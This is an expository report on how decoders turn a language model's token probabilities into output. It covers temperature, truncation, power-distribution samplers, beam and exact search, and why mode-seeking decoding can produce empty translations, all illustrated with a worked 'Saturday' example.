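# How decoding and search turn a language model's text probabilities into choices

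## From next-token probabilities to an output text

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to texts. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do many systems that translate text or write code. Given a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and a second procedure, the decoder, picks one. Some decoders draw an answer at random according to the probabilities. Others search for one with a high probability, or generate several candidates and keep the one that a separate program rates highest. The same model can therefore give different answers with different decoders.

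Researchers often ask a chatbot to choose between two outcomes and treat the reply as evidence of what it values. Because two components produce the reply, it isn't obvious which one the evidence is about.

### What the network computes

A language model's neural network works on tokens, which *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) defines as words or parts of words. Its vocabulary is fixed and often contains tens of thousands of tokens. The network starts from the prompt, a text such as a user's question, and computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the token fits better as the next one.

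Scores can be negative and don't add up to anything in particular, so a function called the softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

p(token) = exp(score of the token) / sum of exp(score) over the whole vocabulary

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores of 3, 2 and 0. The softmax raises e to each score, giving roughly 20.1, 7.4 and 1, then divides each result by their sum, 28.5. The tokens' probabilities are therefore about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. Adding 10 to all three scores would leave these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the gaps between scores. No token has a probability of exactly zero, because e raised to any power is positive.

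The meaning of a language model's next-token probabilities depends on how the model was trained. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the network's basic job as estimating which tokens are likely to come next, assuming the text comes from the same source as the huge body of public writing in the training data. Before any further training, a high probability is therefore a forecast about text. Commercial developers usually train the network further, partly on human feedback, and its probabilities are then less clearly forecasts.

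The network only ever scores the next token. The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule of probability, which multiplies the steps together:

p(text | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × p(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

The last factor is the probability of a special end-of-text token, as the definition in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) shows. Without it, the formula would give the probability that an answer *starts* with some words, so the probability of "Stay home" would include that of "Stay home and read". In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, a study of machine translation, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) write the same rule in logarithms, which turns the product into a sum. Every term in that sum is negative, so extending a text always lowers its probability.

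Suppose now that someone asks a model what to do on Saturday, and that only three answers have any probability worth counting. (A real model would leave a little for "Go hiking" and for any amount of gibberish.)

| Text | Next-token probabilities, multiplied | Probability of the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 0.45 × 1 | 0.45 |
| Take the train | 0.55 × 1 × 0.509 | 0.28 |
| Take the bus | 0.55 × 1 × 0.491 | 0.27 |

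The first word is "Take" with probability 0.55 and "Stay" with probability 0.45. "Stay" is always followed by "home", and "Take" by "the". After "Take the", the next word can be "train" or "bus", with "train" very slightly more probable. Each text is certain to end where the table ends it. The differences in score behind these probabilities are small. The softmax produces 0.55 and 0.45 when the score for "Take" is only 0.2 higher than the score for "Stay". "Take" is the more probable first word, but "Stay home" is the most probable answer because the probability of "Take" is split almost evenly between two answers.

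### What the decoder adds

The network by itself is a function that takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a table of probabilities for the next one. The table does not contain an answer to the person's question. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, calls this function the "bare-bones" model and writes that it "doesn't do anything until it is embedded in a larger system".

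The smallest such system is a loop that runs the network on the prompt, draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the prompt, and repeats until it draws the end-of-text token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the draw with a line of length 1, cut into one piece per word, each as long as the word's probability. The word drawn is the one whose piece a random point lands on. On Saturday's first draw, "Stay" covers 45% of the line and "Take" the other 55%. If the point lands on "Take", the draw between "train" and "bus" is nearly even. Over many runs, the three answers appear 45%, 28% and 27% of the time.

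That procedure is plain sampling. It is a decoder that somebody chose to use, which is easy to forget because it reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, makes the same point: "It's we who choose to sample tokens".

Shanahan and colleagues describe the possible continuations of a prompt as a tree that branches at every token, and sampling as a walk along one path. No decoder can inspect the whole tree. Stahlberg and Byrne point out that a vocabulary of 32,000 allows more texts of up to 20 words than there are atoms in the observable universe. To improve on a random walk, a decoder therefore needs both a rule for ranking texts and a way to choose which branches to examine, and its output can depend on both.

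*From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey by Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), defines a generator as a function that takes a prompt, a model and some settings and returns a probability distribution over outputs. A decoder that gives the same text every time is a generator that puts all the probability on that text. The survey uses "meta-generator" for programs that call a generator several times and combine the results. This report uses "decoder" for both, since both turn a model's probabilities into an output text.

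For decoders that work one token at a time, Ji and colleagues give a single formula. The decoder first chooses a distribution q over the next token, and only then picks a token from q. It chooses the q that maximizes

(average score under q) − λ × Ω(q)

where Ω is a penalty on some property of q, such as being too concentrated, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The decoder may also restrict which tokens are eligible. With λ at zero and no restrictions, all the probability goes to the top-scoring token, which is greedy decoding; temperature, a number that sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities, fits the same formula under a different penalty. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) uses the formula to draw a boundary: the scores come from the model, while the penalty, its weight and the restrictions make up the decoder.

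The boundary is clear in theory, but the formula works token by token and does not directly describe rules that compare finished texts. We need a few more terms to describe those rules.

### Scorers, utilities and KL divergence

A scorer is any function that ranks candidate texts, such as a suite of tests that code has to pass or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict how people would rate an answer. Best-of-n decoding draws n texts from the language model and outputs the one the scorer ranks highest, so it needs only a model and a scorer. Welleck and colleagues point out that in practice nobody knows how to measure how acceptable an output is to the user. A reward function approximates this acceptability, and the scorer approximates the reward function. A text can therefore rank first and still disappoint the user.

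A utility is a number that expresses how good an agent considers an outcome. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) gives the standard definition, in which x has a higher utility than y exactly when the agent prefers x to y. Such numbers exist, at least for a finite list of outcomes, if the agent's preferences are complete (for every pair, it prefers one outcome or ranks them equally) and transitive (if it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z). Only the order of the numbers matters for this definition, so doubling them all, or squaring them if they are all positive, gives utilities that represent the same preferences. The sizes of the gaps between utilities also matter when calculating an expected utility, which is an average over several possible outcomes.

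Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a selection procedure has moved the outputs away from the base distribution, meaning the probabilities over texts from which it draws its candidates. Selection multiplies each text's probability by some factor. The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of that factor, averaged over the texts the procedure actually outputs, and its unit is the nat. Plain sampling has a divergence of zero because every factor is 1. A procedure that always answers "Stay home" raises that text's probability from 0.45 to 1, so its divergence is ln(1/0.45), or about 0.80 nats. Always answering "Take the bus" gives 1.31 nats because that text had a lower probability to begin with. KL divergence doesn't measure whether the outputs got better or worse.

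### Whose preference the output shows

The same probabilities in the table above can lead to any of the three Saturday answers, even without random sampling. Some common decoding rules favour "Stay home", others favour "Take the train", and others, with a suitable scorer or utility, favour "Take the bus". When the system outputs one of these texts, whose preference does the text show?

Technical writers use "prefer" and "preference" to describe both a model's probabilities and the decoder that turns them into text. Stahlberg and Byrne report that their translation model "often prefers an empty translation", meaning that it gives the empty text a higher probability than any other. Ji and colleagues use "structural preferences" for the penalty in the decoder. Neither usage is wrong, so usage alone can't settle whether a preference belongs to the model or the decoder.

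A preference that appears in a language model's output could belong to the model, the decoder, both together, or neither. Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between pairs of outcomes, and they interpret the choices as reflecting the model's underlying order over outcomes, which becomes more coherent in larger models. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, complicate this view by suggesting that the preferences a model displays may belong to whichever persona it has adopted. The preference could instead belong to the decoder, since the network only supplies numbers and the decoder uses them to select the output. *Imprompt* (2026), a paper on programming with prompts, treats the model and the decoding policy as jointly determining the distribution from which responses come, which would fit a preference that belongs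 to both. Shanahan and colleagues are close to the view that it belongs to neither, because they describe a base model plus a sampling loop as a simulator that has no preferences and merely plays characters who seem to have them.

Which of these answers is right depends on how we define a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "agent A prefers X to Y", and reports a long dispute over what makes such a statement true. Behaviourists say preferences are just patterns in choices. Mentalists say they are states of mind, which a machine would lack. Functionalists identify them by the role they play in producing behaviour, whether in people, animals or machines, and count them as real if the best theory of that behaviour needs them.

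The functionalist view suits the question about decoders best because it leaves open whether a program can have preferences. A preference here is an ordering of outcomes that explains which ones the system selects.

Any single output fits some ordering, because we can always rank that output first. An ordering explains something when it also predicts selections that weren't used to construct it. Even then, it may not explain other kinds of selection. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted orderings to the choices of seven language models, and the orderings predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94%. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a winning entry would bring about an outcome ranked high or low in the model's own ordering. Blind judges favoured the version written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time,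 no better than chance, although versions written after a plain appeal for more effort won 76.8% of comparisons.

The definition doesn't quite fit random decoders. No ordering of the three Saturday texts explains why a particular draw produced "Take the bus"; at most, it explains how often that happens over many draws. Mazeika and colleagues deal with the same difficulty by recording how often a model chooses x over y and fitting utilities to those frequencies.

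The term "outcomes" is also loose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a polite dinner guest. She takes nothing when offered the last apple in the basket or nothing, but takes the apple when offered an apple, an orange or nothing. No ordering of "apple" and "nothing" fits both choices, but an ordering can fit them if taking the apple is described as "taking the last piece of fruit" in the first case and "taking one of several" in the second.

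Language models raise the same problem, because an outcome could be a token, a whole text, or what the person ends up doing on Saturday. "Take" is a more probable first token than "Stay", but "Stay home" is a more probable whole text than either of the two that begin with "Take". Both orderings come from the same distribution, and the decoder determines which one the output follows.

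## Temperature on single tokens and on whole texts

Temperature is one of the commonest decoder settings. It is a number T by which the decoder divides every score before applying the softmax:

p_T(token) = exp(score / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over the whole vocabulary

Dividing the scores by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, the model's probabilities stay the same. Temperatures below 1 widen the relative gaps between the tokens' probabilities, and temperatures above 1 narrow them. At very high temperatures, every token in the vocabulary is about equally likely.

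In the Saturday example, the model gives "Take" a 55% probability of being the first word and "Stay" 45%. At T = 0.5, the decoder squares both probabilities, giving 0.3025 and 0.2025, which rescale to about 60% and 40%. At T = 0.1, it raises them to the tenth power, which gives about 88% and 12% after rescaling. At T = 0.01, "Stay" would turn up about once in half a billion draws. T = 0 would require dividing by zero, so it is defined as a limit, in which the decoder always takes the top token. Anyone who ran this model at a very low temperature would see "Take" almost every time and might think the model strongly preferred it, when the decoder had exaggerated a nearly even split.

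In the general formula for token-by-token decoders, sampling at temperature T maximizes

average score + T × entropy

where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of ln(1/probability), so it is zero when one option has all the probability.

High temperatures raise the probability of bad tokens along with good ones. In the earlier example with scores of 3, 2 and 0, setting T = 2 raises the weakest token from 3.5% to about 12%, and a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of weak tokens. Many decoders therefore truncate the list before drawing. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p truncation, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Truncation reduces the probability of the removed tokens to zero, which temperature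 never does. With top-p at 0.5, "Take" alone reaches the threshold on Saturday, so the model's most probable answer, "Stay home", becomes impossible.

### Squaring a sum and summing squares

Temperature works on one token at a time. A decoder could instead sharpen the probabilities of finished texts, which leads to the power distribution:

π(text) = p(text)^α / sum of p(text)^α over all possible texts

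With α = 1 this is plain sampling, and a larger α shifts probability toward the texts that were already the most probable. Since T = 0.5 squares probabilities and so does α = 2, it is natural to assume that the two give the same result. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call this "a common misconception" and prove it false. The Saturday answers show how far apart the two can be:

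| Decoder | Stay home | Take the train | Take the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 45% | 28% | 27% |
| Temperature, T = 0.5 | 40% | 31% | 29% |
| Power distribution, α = 2 | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Temperature, T = 0.25 | 31% | 37% | 32% |
| Power distribution, α = 4 | 78% | 12% | 10% |

Lowering the temperature makes the most probable text, "Stay home", less likely under temperature sampling. As the temperature approaches zero, temperature sampling always gives "Take the train", while the power distribution always gives "Stay home".

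The reason lies in the first word. The probability of "Take" is the sum of the probabilities of the two texts that begin with it. Temperature squares that sum, so "Take" gets a weight of (0.28 + 0.27)² = 0.3025 against 0.45² = 0.2025 for "Stay". The power distribution squares each text first and adds afterwards, so "Take" gets only 0.28² + 0.27² = 0.151, and "Stay" wins. In general, for a candidate next token:

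- weight under token temperature = (sum of p(text) over all its futures)^α
- weight under the power distribution = sum of p(text)^α over all its futures

Temperature therefore favors tokens with many possible continuations, even when none of them is especially probable. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) derives the exact difference for any two tokens. It depends only on the Rényi entropy of their continuations, a relative of ordinary entropy that equals ln(sum of p^α) / (1 − α). "Stay" has a single continuation, so its Rényi entropy is 0, while "Take" splits almost evenly in two, which gives 0.69. Multiplying the difference between these entropies by 1 − α and exponentiating gives a factor of one half, so the odds of "Take" against "Stay" fall from 1.49 under temperature to 0.75 under the power distribution.

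That factor can be much smaller. If "Take" led to a hundred equally probable answers, its weight at α = 2 would drop to 0.003, while its weight under temperature would stay at 0.3025. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), which shares its main title with Karan and Du's paper, shows that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for texts of two tokens.

The difference matters most when an early token commits the model to a line of reasoning. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to add 2 and 2. It starts by planning with probability 0.4 and guessing with probability 0.6. A plan leads to the right answer 95% of the time and a guess 55% of the time. At T = 0.25, the model starts with a plan only 16.5% of the time, because guessing is the more probable first step. At α = 4, the single text "plan,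 calculate, answer 4" gets about 55% of the probability, because the probability of guessing is split between texts with right and wrong answers. The chance of a correct answer is 71% under plain sampling, about 74% at the low temperature and 86% under the power distribution.

The numbers in that example were favourable. If the model had put most of its probability on one wrong answer, the same rule would have amplified the mistake.

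### Drawing samples from the power distribution

Computing the power distribution directly would mean adding up p(text)^α over every possible text, which nobody can do. Karan and Du get around this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from 1950s physics for sampling from a distribution when only the *ratios* between its probabilities are known. The unknown sum cancels out of every ratio. Their sampler works as follows:

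1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, using ordinary sampling at temperature 1/α.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far. Keep everything before it and regenerate everything after it, again at temperature 1/α.
3. Compare the new version with the old one and either accept it or go back to the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then move on to the next block, up to a limit of 3,072 tokens.

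The probability of accepting in step 3 is the following ratio, or 1 if the ratio is larger than 1:

[p(new)^α / p(old)^α] × [q(old | new) / q(new | old)]

Here q(new | old) is the probability that step 2 would turn the old text into the new one. The first bracket favours the more probable text. The second corrects for the low-temperature proposals producing some texts more often than others.

Suppose α is 2, the current text is "Take the train", and the sampler regenerates it from the first word and gets "Stay home". The first bracket is 0.2025 / 0.0784, or 2.58. Sampling at T = 0.5 proposes "Take the train" 31% of the time and "Stay home" 40% of the time, so the second bracket is 0.77. The product is 2, so the sampler accepts the move. For the opposite move the product is one half, so the sampler accepts it half the time. Over many steps, these rejections raise the share of "Stay home" from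 40%, its share of the proposals, to the 57% in the table.

The algorithm is guaranteed to reach the right distribution only if it runs for long enough. Karan and Du acknowledge that the number of steps needed can grow exponentially in bad cases. This is most likely to be a problem for long texts. They used ten steps per block, which worked in their tests.

### Accuracy against reinforcement learning

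Karan and Du became interested in the power distribution because of a dispute about reinforcement learning, which trains a model further by rewarding correct answers. Some researchers suspect that this training mostly raises the probability of solutions the model could already produce. If so, sharpening the original model's distribution should give similar gains.

They compared their sampler with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard method that samples several answers to each question, scores them, and adjusts the network toward the better ones. The GRPO models had trained on competition mathematics. The tests were MATH500 (500 competition problems), HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (198 hard multiple-choice science questions). The three models were small, with open weights. The table gives the percentage of questions each method answered correctly with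 a single answer:

| Model and test | Plain sampling | T = 0.25 | Power, α = 4 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
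| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

The sampler comes within four points of GRPO on mathematics for both Qwen models and beats it on programming, without any training. Most of its gain over plain sampling comes from lowering the token temperature, which is a much simpler method. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, lowering the token temperature accounts for 19 of the 25 points, and sharpening whole texts adds the other 6.

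The programming scores deserve some suspicion. Karan and Du report identical plain-sampling scores for the two Qwen models on both HumanEval and GPQA, which would be an odd coincidence. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests and got 64.0% on HumanEval with plain sampling from Qwen2.5-7B, almost double Karan and Du's figure, though Zhou and colleagues got 33.0%. For Phi-3.5-mini, Karan and Du's sampler beats low temperature by about 15 points in their own table and by 3 points in Zhou and colleagues' tests, but scores 3 points below it in Azizi and colleagues' tests. Differences in prompts and in how the test extracts the code probably explain much of this. GRPO is also a weak baseline for Phi on programming, since the training made the model worse. The mathematics results are more consistent. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the sampler beat low temperature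 by about 5 points for both Qwen models, close to the original 6 and 8.

Power sampling also keeps more variety than reinforcement learning. Azizi and colleagues drew up to 16 answers per MATH500 problem and counted a problem as solved if any of them was correct. Power sampling solved about 98% of the problems, while the GRPO model levelled off near 90%. Power sampling can still produce less variety than plain sampling, and *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) argues that this can harm methods that vote among several answers.

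### Faster samplers

Karan and Du estimate that, with all this regeneration, their sampler generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding on MATH500. The waiting time grows by an even larger factor, because each accept-or-reject decision has to finish before the next can begin. Azizi and colleagues measured it at 16 to 28 times normal.

Their alternative, Power-SMC, writes 64 candidate texts in parallel at temperature 1/α and gives each a weight. At every step it multiplies a candidate's weight by the sum of p^α over the possible next tokens, which is close to 1 when the model is nearly certain of the next token and small when it is not. On Saturday with α = 2, every candidate gets a factor of 0.505 for the first word. Those that began with "Take" get a further factor of about 0.5 at the choice between "train" and "bus", so they end up with half the weight of "Stay home", which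 exactly cancels the advantage that temperature gave them. When the weights become too uneven, the program discards light candidates and duplicates heavy ones, and at the end it draws one candidate according to weight. Azizi and colleagues prove that no other rule for writing the candidates gives steadier weights than temperature 1/α, if the rule can use only the tokens so far. Power-SMC scored 76.1% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, slightly above the Metropolis–Hastings sampler, and took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary decoding.

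Ji and colleagues' method, Scalable Power Sampling, instead looks ahead before choosing each token. They show that the power distribution's weight for a token is its low-temperature weight multiplied by a factor that depends on how probable its continuations are. In the Saturday example, this factor is 1 for "Stay" and about 0.5 for "Take". The method estimates the factor by sampling a few continuations of each leading candidate and checking their probabilities. It reached 75.8% accuracy on MATH500 and took 0.22 minutes per problem, compared with 2.5 minutes for Metropolis–Hastings.

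Zhou and colleagues kept the original algorithm but cut the text where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. These places tend to be decision points. A random cut usually lands in the middle of a calculation, so the sampler rewrites details and seldom changes the approach. On the 2026 AIME, a harder mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 13.1% with the new cuts, 9.5% with random cuts and 4.8% with plain sampling.

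Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, found that the original sampler scored below plain sampling on most of their tests with a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. They also found that when the sampler regenerates a text, it stops at the text's current length, so an accepted change can shorten the text but never lengthen it. They fixed this and ran several samplers side by side at different values of α, letting them swap texts so that those with flatter distributions could explore and those with sharper ones could refine. With Qwen3-8B, this version scored 88.0% on MATH500, compared with 83.9% for plain sampling and 86.4% for GRPO.

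Lowering the ordinary temperature can also hurt performance once a model has had reasoning training. In Ji and colleagues' tests, T = 0.25 cut the MATH500 score of DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, a model trained with GRPO, from 49.2% to 41.2%. Power sampling left the score about the same, at 50.2%. More sharpening seems to help little when training has already sharpened the distribution.

It is less clear whether any of these programs actually draws from the power distribution. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that as α rises, the Metropolis–Hastings sampler gets stuck and accepts almost only texts more probable than the current one. Look-ahead methods have a related problem, because the probabilities of continuations hundreds of tokens long differ so much that the single most probable one dominates the estimate. On this account, the samplers are searching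 for probable texts, and the exact value of α hardly matters. Karan and Du's results fit that fairly well, since their accuracy was roughly stable for every α from 2 upward. Ji and colleagues found a clear peak at 4 or 5, however, so α may matter more in their method. I would treat the power distribution as what these decoders are designed to sample from, and as only a loose description of what they output.

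### Is log-probability a utility?

The power distribution has a neat characterization as the solution to a maximization problem. Of all the ways to distribute probability over texts, it is the one that maximizes

α × (average log-probability of the text under the model) + entropy

To see why, take any distribution q and work out its KL divergence from the power distribution π. Writing Z for the sum in π's denominator, the definition gives

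KL(q from π) = −entropy of q − α × (average of ln p under q) + ln Z

Z doesn't depend on q, so maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the divergence. The divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when q equals π.

On Saturday with α = 2, the power distribution scores −1.04 on this objective, plain sampling scores −1.07, and always answering "Stay home" scores −1.60. Sampling at T = 0.5 scores −1.10, which is worse than plain sampling.

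Tomihari and Sato derive the same distribution from reinforcement learning. They take a standard training objective, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, and use the text's log-probability under that model as the reward. The policy that maximizes this objective is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. (Dividing the objective by β and writing out the divergence gives the formula above.) They also use this result to train a model toward the power distribution.

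The existence of such a formula can't be evidence that a system has preferences, because every probability distribution has one: any distribution p maximizes average log-probability under p plus entropy. The formula closely resembles expected-utility maximization, with log-probability as the utility and entropy as a term that rewards variety. But at α = 1 it describes plain sampling, so a loop that just draws tokens at random also maximizes log-probability plus entropy.

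A stronger claim is that one fixed set of numbers predicts behaviour across different settings. Someone who knows the model's text probabilities can calculate the odds between two texts at α = 2, 4 or 8, and could then check them. By the standard used here, an ordering that predicts new selections this way explains something, but the explanation must also include the decoder. Under token temperature, the same model's whole-text log-probabilities do not correctly predict the Saturday answers, because "Take the train" overtakes "Stay home" at T = 0.25.

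Log-probability is also a strange utility because it depends on wording. Suppose the model sometimes said "Stay in" instead of "Stay home", with the 0.45 divided equally between the two. Its forecast for Saturday would be unchanged, but the two texts would have squared probabilities of 0.051 each, and at α = 2 the chance of being told to stay at home would drop from 57% to 40%. "Take the train" would become the most probable single text. A utility over what the person does on Saturday would give both wordings the same value, regardless of how many wordings there were.

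Log-probability also doesn't reliably track what the user wants. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* that a small increase in α changes the chance of a correct answer at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and log-probability. More sharpening therefore helps on a given question if the correct answers are on average more probable than the incorrect ones, and hurts if they are less probable. They tried five values of α on 20 MATH500 problems. Accuracy on one problem was highest at α = 16, while accuracy on another was already 100% at α = 2. With α = 4 for every problem, accuracy averaged 17 percentage points lower than with the best α for each problem.

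Even within mathematics, other signals can improve on power sampling. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (Meng, Xie and Chen, 2026) adds a second term to the power distribution's target, which rewards texts for which the network's predictions stay uncertain until its later layers. This method outperformed plain power sampling in all twelve combinations of model and test, typically by about 4 points. The researchers chose this term because it was associated with correct answers.

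## Searching for the most probable text

Sharpening the distribution over whole texts leads in the limit to the mode, the single most probable text, while sharpening each token's distribution can lead to a different text. A decoder can also search for either text directly instead of sampling. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, and exact search finds the most probable whole text. Beam search is between the two: it keeps several partial texts at each step, so it is more likely than greedy decoding to find the mode but isn't guaranteed to.

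Beam search had long been the standard decoder in machine translation, but few researchers knew how often it failed to find the most probable translation until Stahlberg and Byrne measured this in 2019.

### How the three searches work

On Saturday, greedy decoding outputs "Take the train" (probability 0.28) even though "Stay home" is more probable (0.45), because it chooses "Take" over "Stay" as the first word and never revisits that choice.

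Beam search keeps the n best partial texts, where n is the beam size. The version that Stahlberg and Byrne describe works as follows:

1. Start with an empty text.
2. Extend every unfinished text in the beam by every token in the vocabulary, multiplying in the token's probability. Leave finished texts as they are.
3. Keep the n most probable results and discard the rest.
4. If the most probable text in the beam is finished, output it. Otherwise, return to step 2.

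With n = 1, beam search is greedy decoding. With n = 2, the beam holds "Take" and "Stay" after the first step, and "Take the" (0.55) and "Stay home" (0.45) after the second. In the third step, "Take the" splits into "Take the train" (0.28) and "Take the bus" (0.27), while "Stay home" is complete and stays at 0.45. The most probable text in the beam is now complete, so the decoder outputs "Stay home". Beam search can still miss the most probable text. If two other first words had been more probable than "Stay", a beam of two would have dropped it, as greedy decoding does.

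Exact search can prove that a text is the most probable one without examining all the others, because extending a text always lowers its probability. Once the search has found any finished text, with probability γ, it can abandon every partial text whose probability is below γ, along with all its continuations. Stahlberg and Byrne take their first γ from beam search. They then explore depth-first, following one branch to its end before trying the next, and raise γ whenever they find a more probable finished text.

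Suppose the Saturday search starts with "Take the train", which sets γ to 0.28. "Stay" has a probability of 0.45, so the search continues to "Stay home" and raises γ to 0.45. It also continues through "Take" and "Take the", which each have a probability of 0.55, but "Take the train" and "Take the bus" both fall below 0.45. There is nothing left to explore, so "Stay home" must be the mode.

This rule limits how many partial texts the search has to follow. Partial texts of the same length are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and the number with a probability of γ or higher is at most 1/γ. If the best finished text so far has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the search has to follow at most 10,000 partial texts of each length. But when the best text is long, γ can be so small that the rule hardly helps.

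No known method finds the most probable text quickly for every model. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method would also quickly solve a large class of difficult problems. They construct a model that writes a random string of zeros and ones and then checks whether the string solves a logic puzzle. If it does, the text ends. If it doesn't, the model adds one of two tokens at random, which halves the text's probability. The most probable text is therefore a solution to the puzzle whenever one exists. Sampling from the same model takes only coin flips and one check.

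### Empty translations

Stahlberg and Byrne applied all three searches to a model that translated 2,169 sentences of English news into German. They distinguished search errors, in which the decoder fails to find the model's most probable text, from model errors, in which the model gives a bad text a higher probability than a good one. They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording matches a human translation.

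| Decoder | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, n = 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation contained only the end-of-text token. The usual decoders failed to find these empty translations, which hid the problem. Decoding with a beam size of 100 took ten times as long and only reduced search errors to 53.6%, and BLEU fell because the translations became too short. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that these systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors", and considered this highly unsatisfactory.

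A larger and better model still gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8% of sentences. The problem was worst for long sentences. In the main experiment, the most probable translation was empty for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens. Banning the empty translation didn't help much. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the original sentence, many of the most probable ones were only slightly longer than that minimum.

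### Why short texts win

An empty translation has no words to lower its probability, but a good model should still give it a very low probability. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) examines why models sometimes fail to do this.

One reason an empty translation can be more probable than a full one is label smoothing, a common training technique. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct next word toward 1. With label smoothing, the target is typically 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 is spread over the rest of the vocabulary. In a German-to-English model trained without smoothing, a typical 20-word translation had a probability of about 1 in 3,000, compared with 1 in 7,600 for the empty one. With smoothing, the figures were 1 in 27,000 and 1 in 12,000, so the empty translation was more probable.

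*The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding* (2022) considers the extreme case of a model that matches its smoothed targets perfectly. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the end-of-text token would always have a probability of at least 0.1/32,000, or 1 in 320,000. 0.9 multiplied by itself 121 times is smaller than that, so with an unlimited beam the model could never produce more than 121 tokens, however long the original was.

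Smoothing can't be the whole explanation, because 43% of the German-to-English translations were still empty without it. Shi and colleagues also blame the end-of-text token, which is the same for texts of every length. It is very common in training, so the network gives it some probability even at the first position, where it never appeared in their data. They gave each length its own end token, and empty translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. (They used a beam of 512 on 200 sentences, so these figures are not from exact search.)

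The usual remedy changes what the decoder maximizes without changing the model. Length normalization divides a text's log-probability by its number of tokens. On Saturday, that gives −0.40 for "Stay home" and −0.42 for "Take the train", so the shorter answer still leads, but only slightly. Stahlberg and Byrne tested the method on about half of their sentences, because exact search becomes much slower when a text's score can rise as it gets longer. Exact search scored 27.2 BLEU without normalization and 36.4 with it, close to the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. They object that the method has no basis in probability theory. The ranking also no longer depends only on the model's probabilities, because the designer chose the divisor.

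High probability did not lower the score when the output was the right length. When Stahlberg and Byrne made exact search match the length of the beam search output, it scored 37.0, the same as beam search, and it scored 37.9 when they gave it the length of the human translation.

### How a little noise spoils the mode

A bad mode looks like evidence of a bad model. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that a perfect model could have one too. (MAP, short for maximum a posteriori, is a common name for choosing the mode.)

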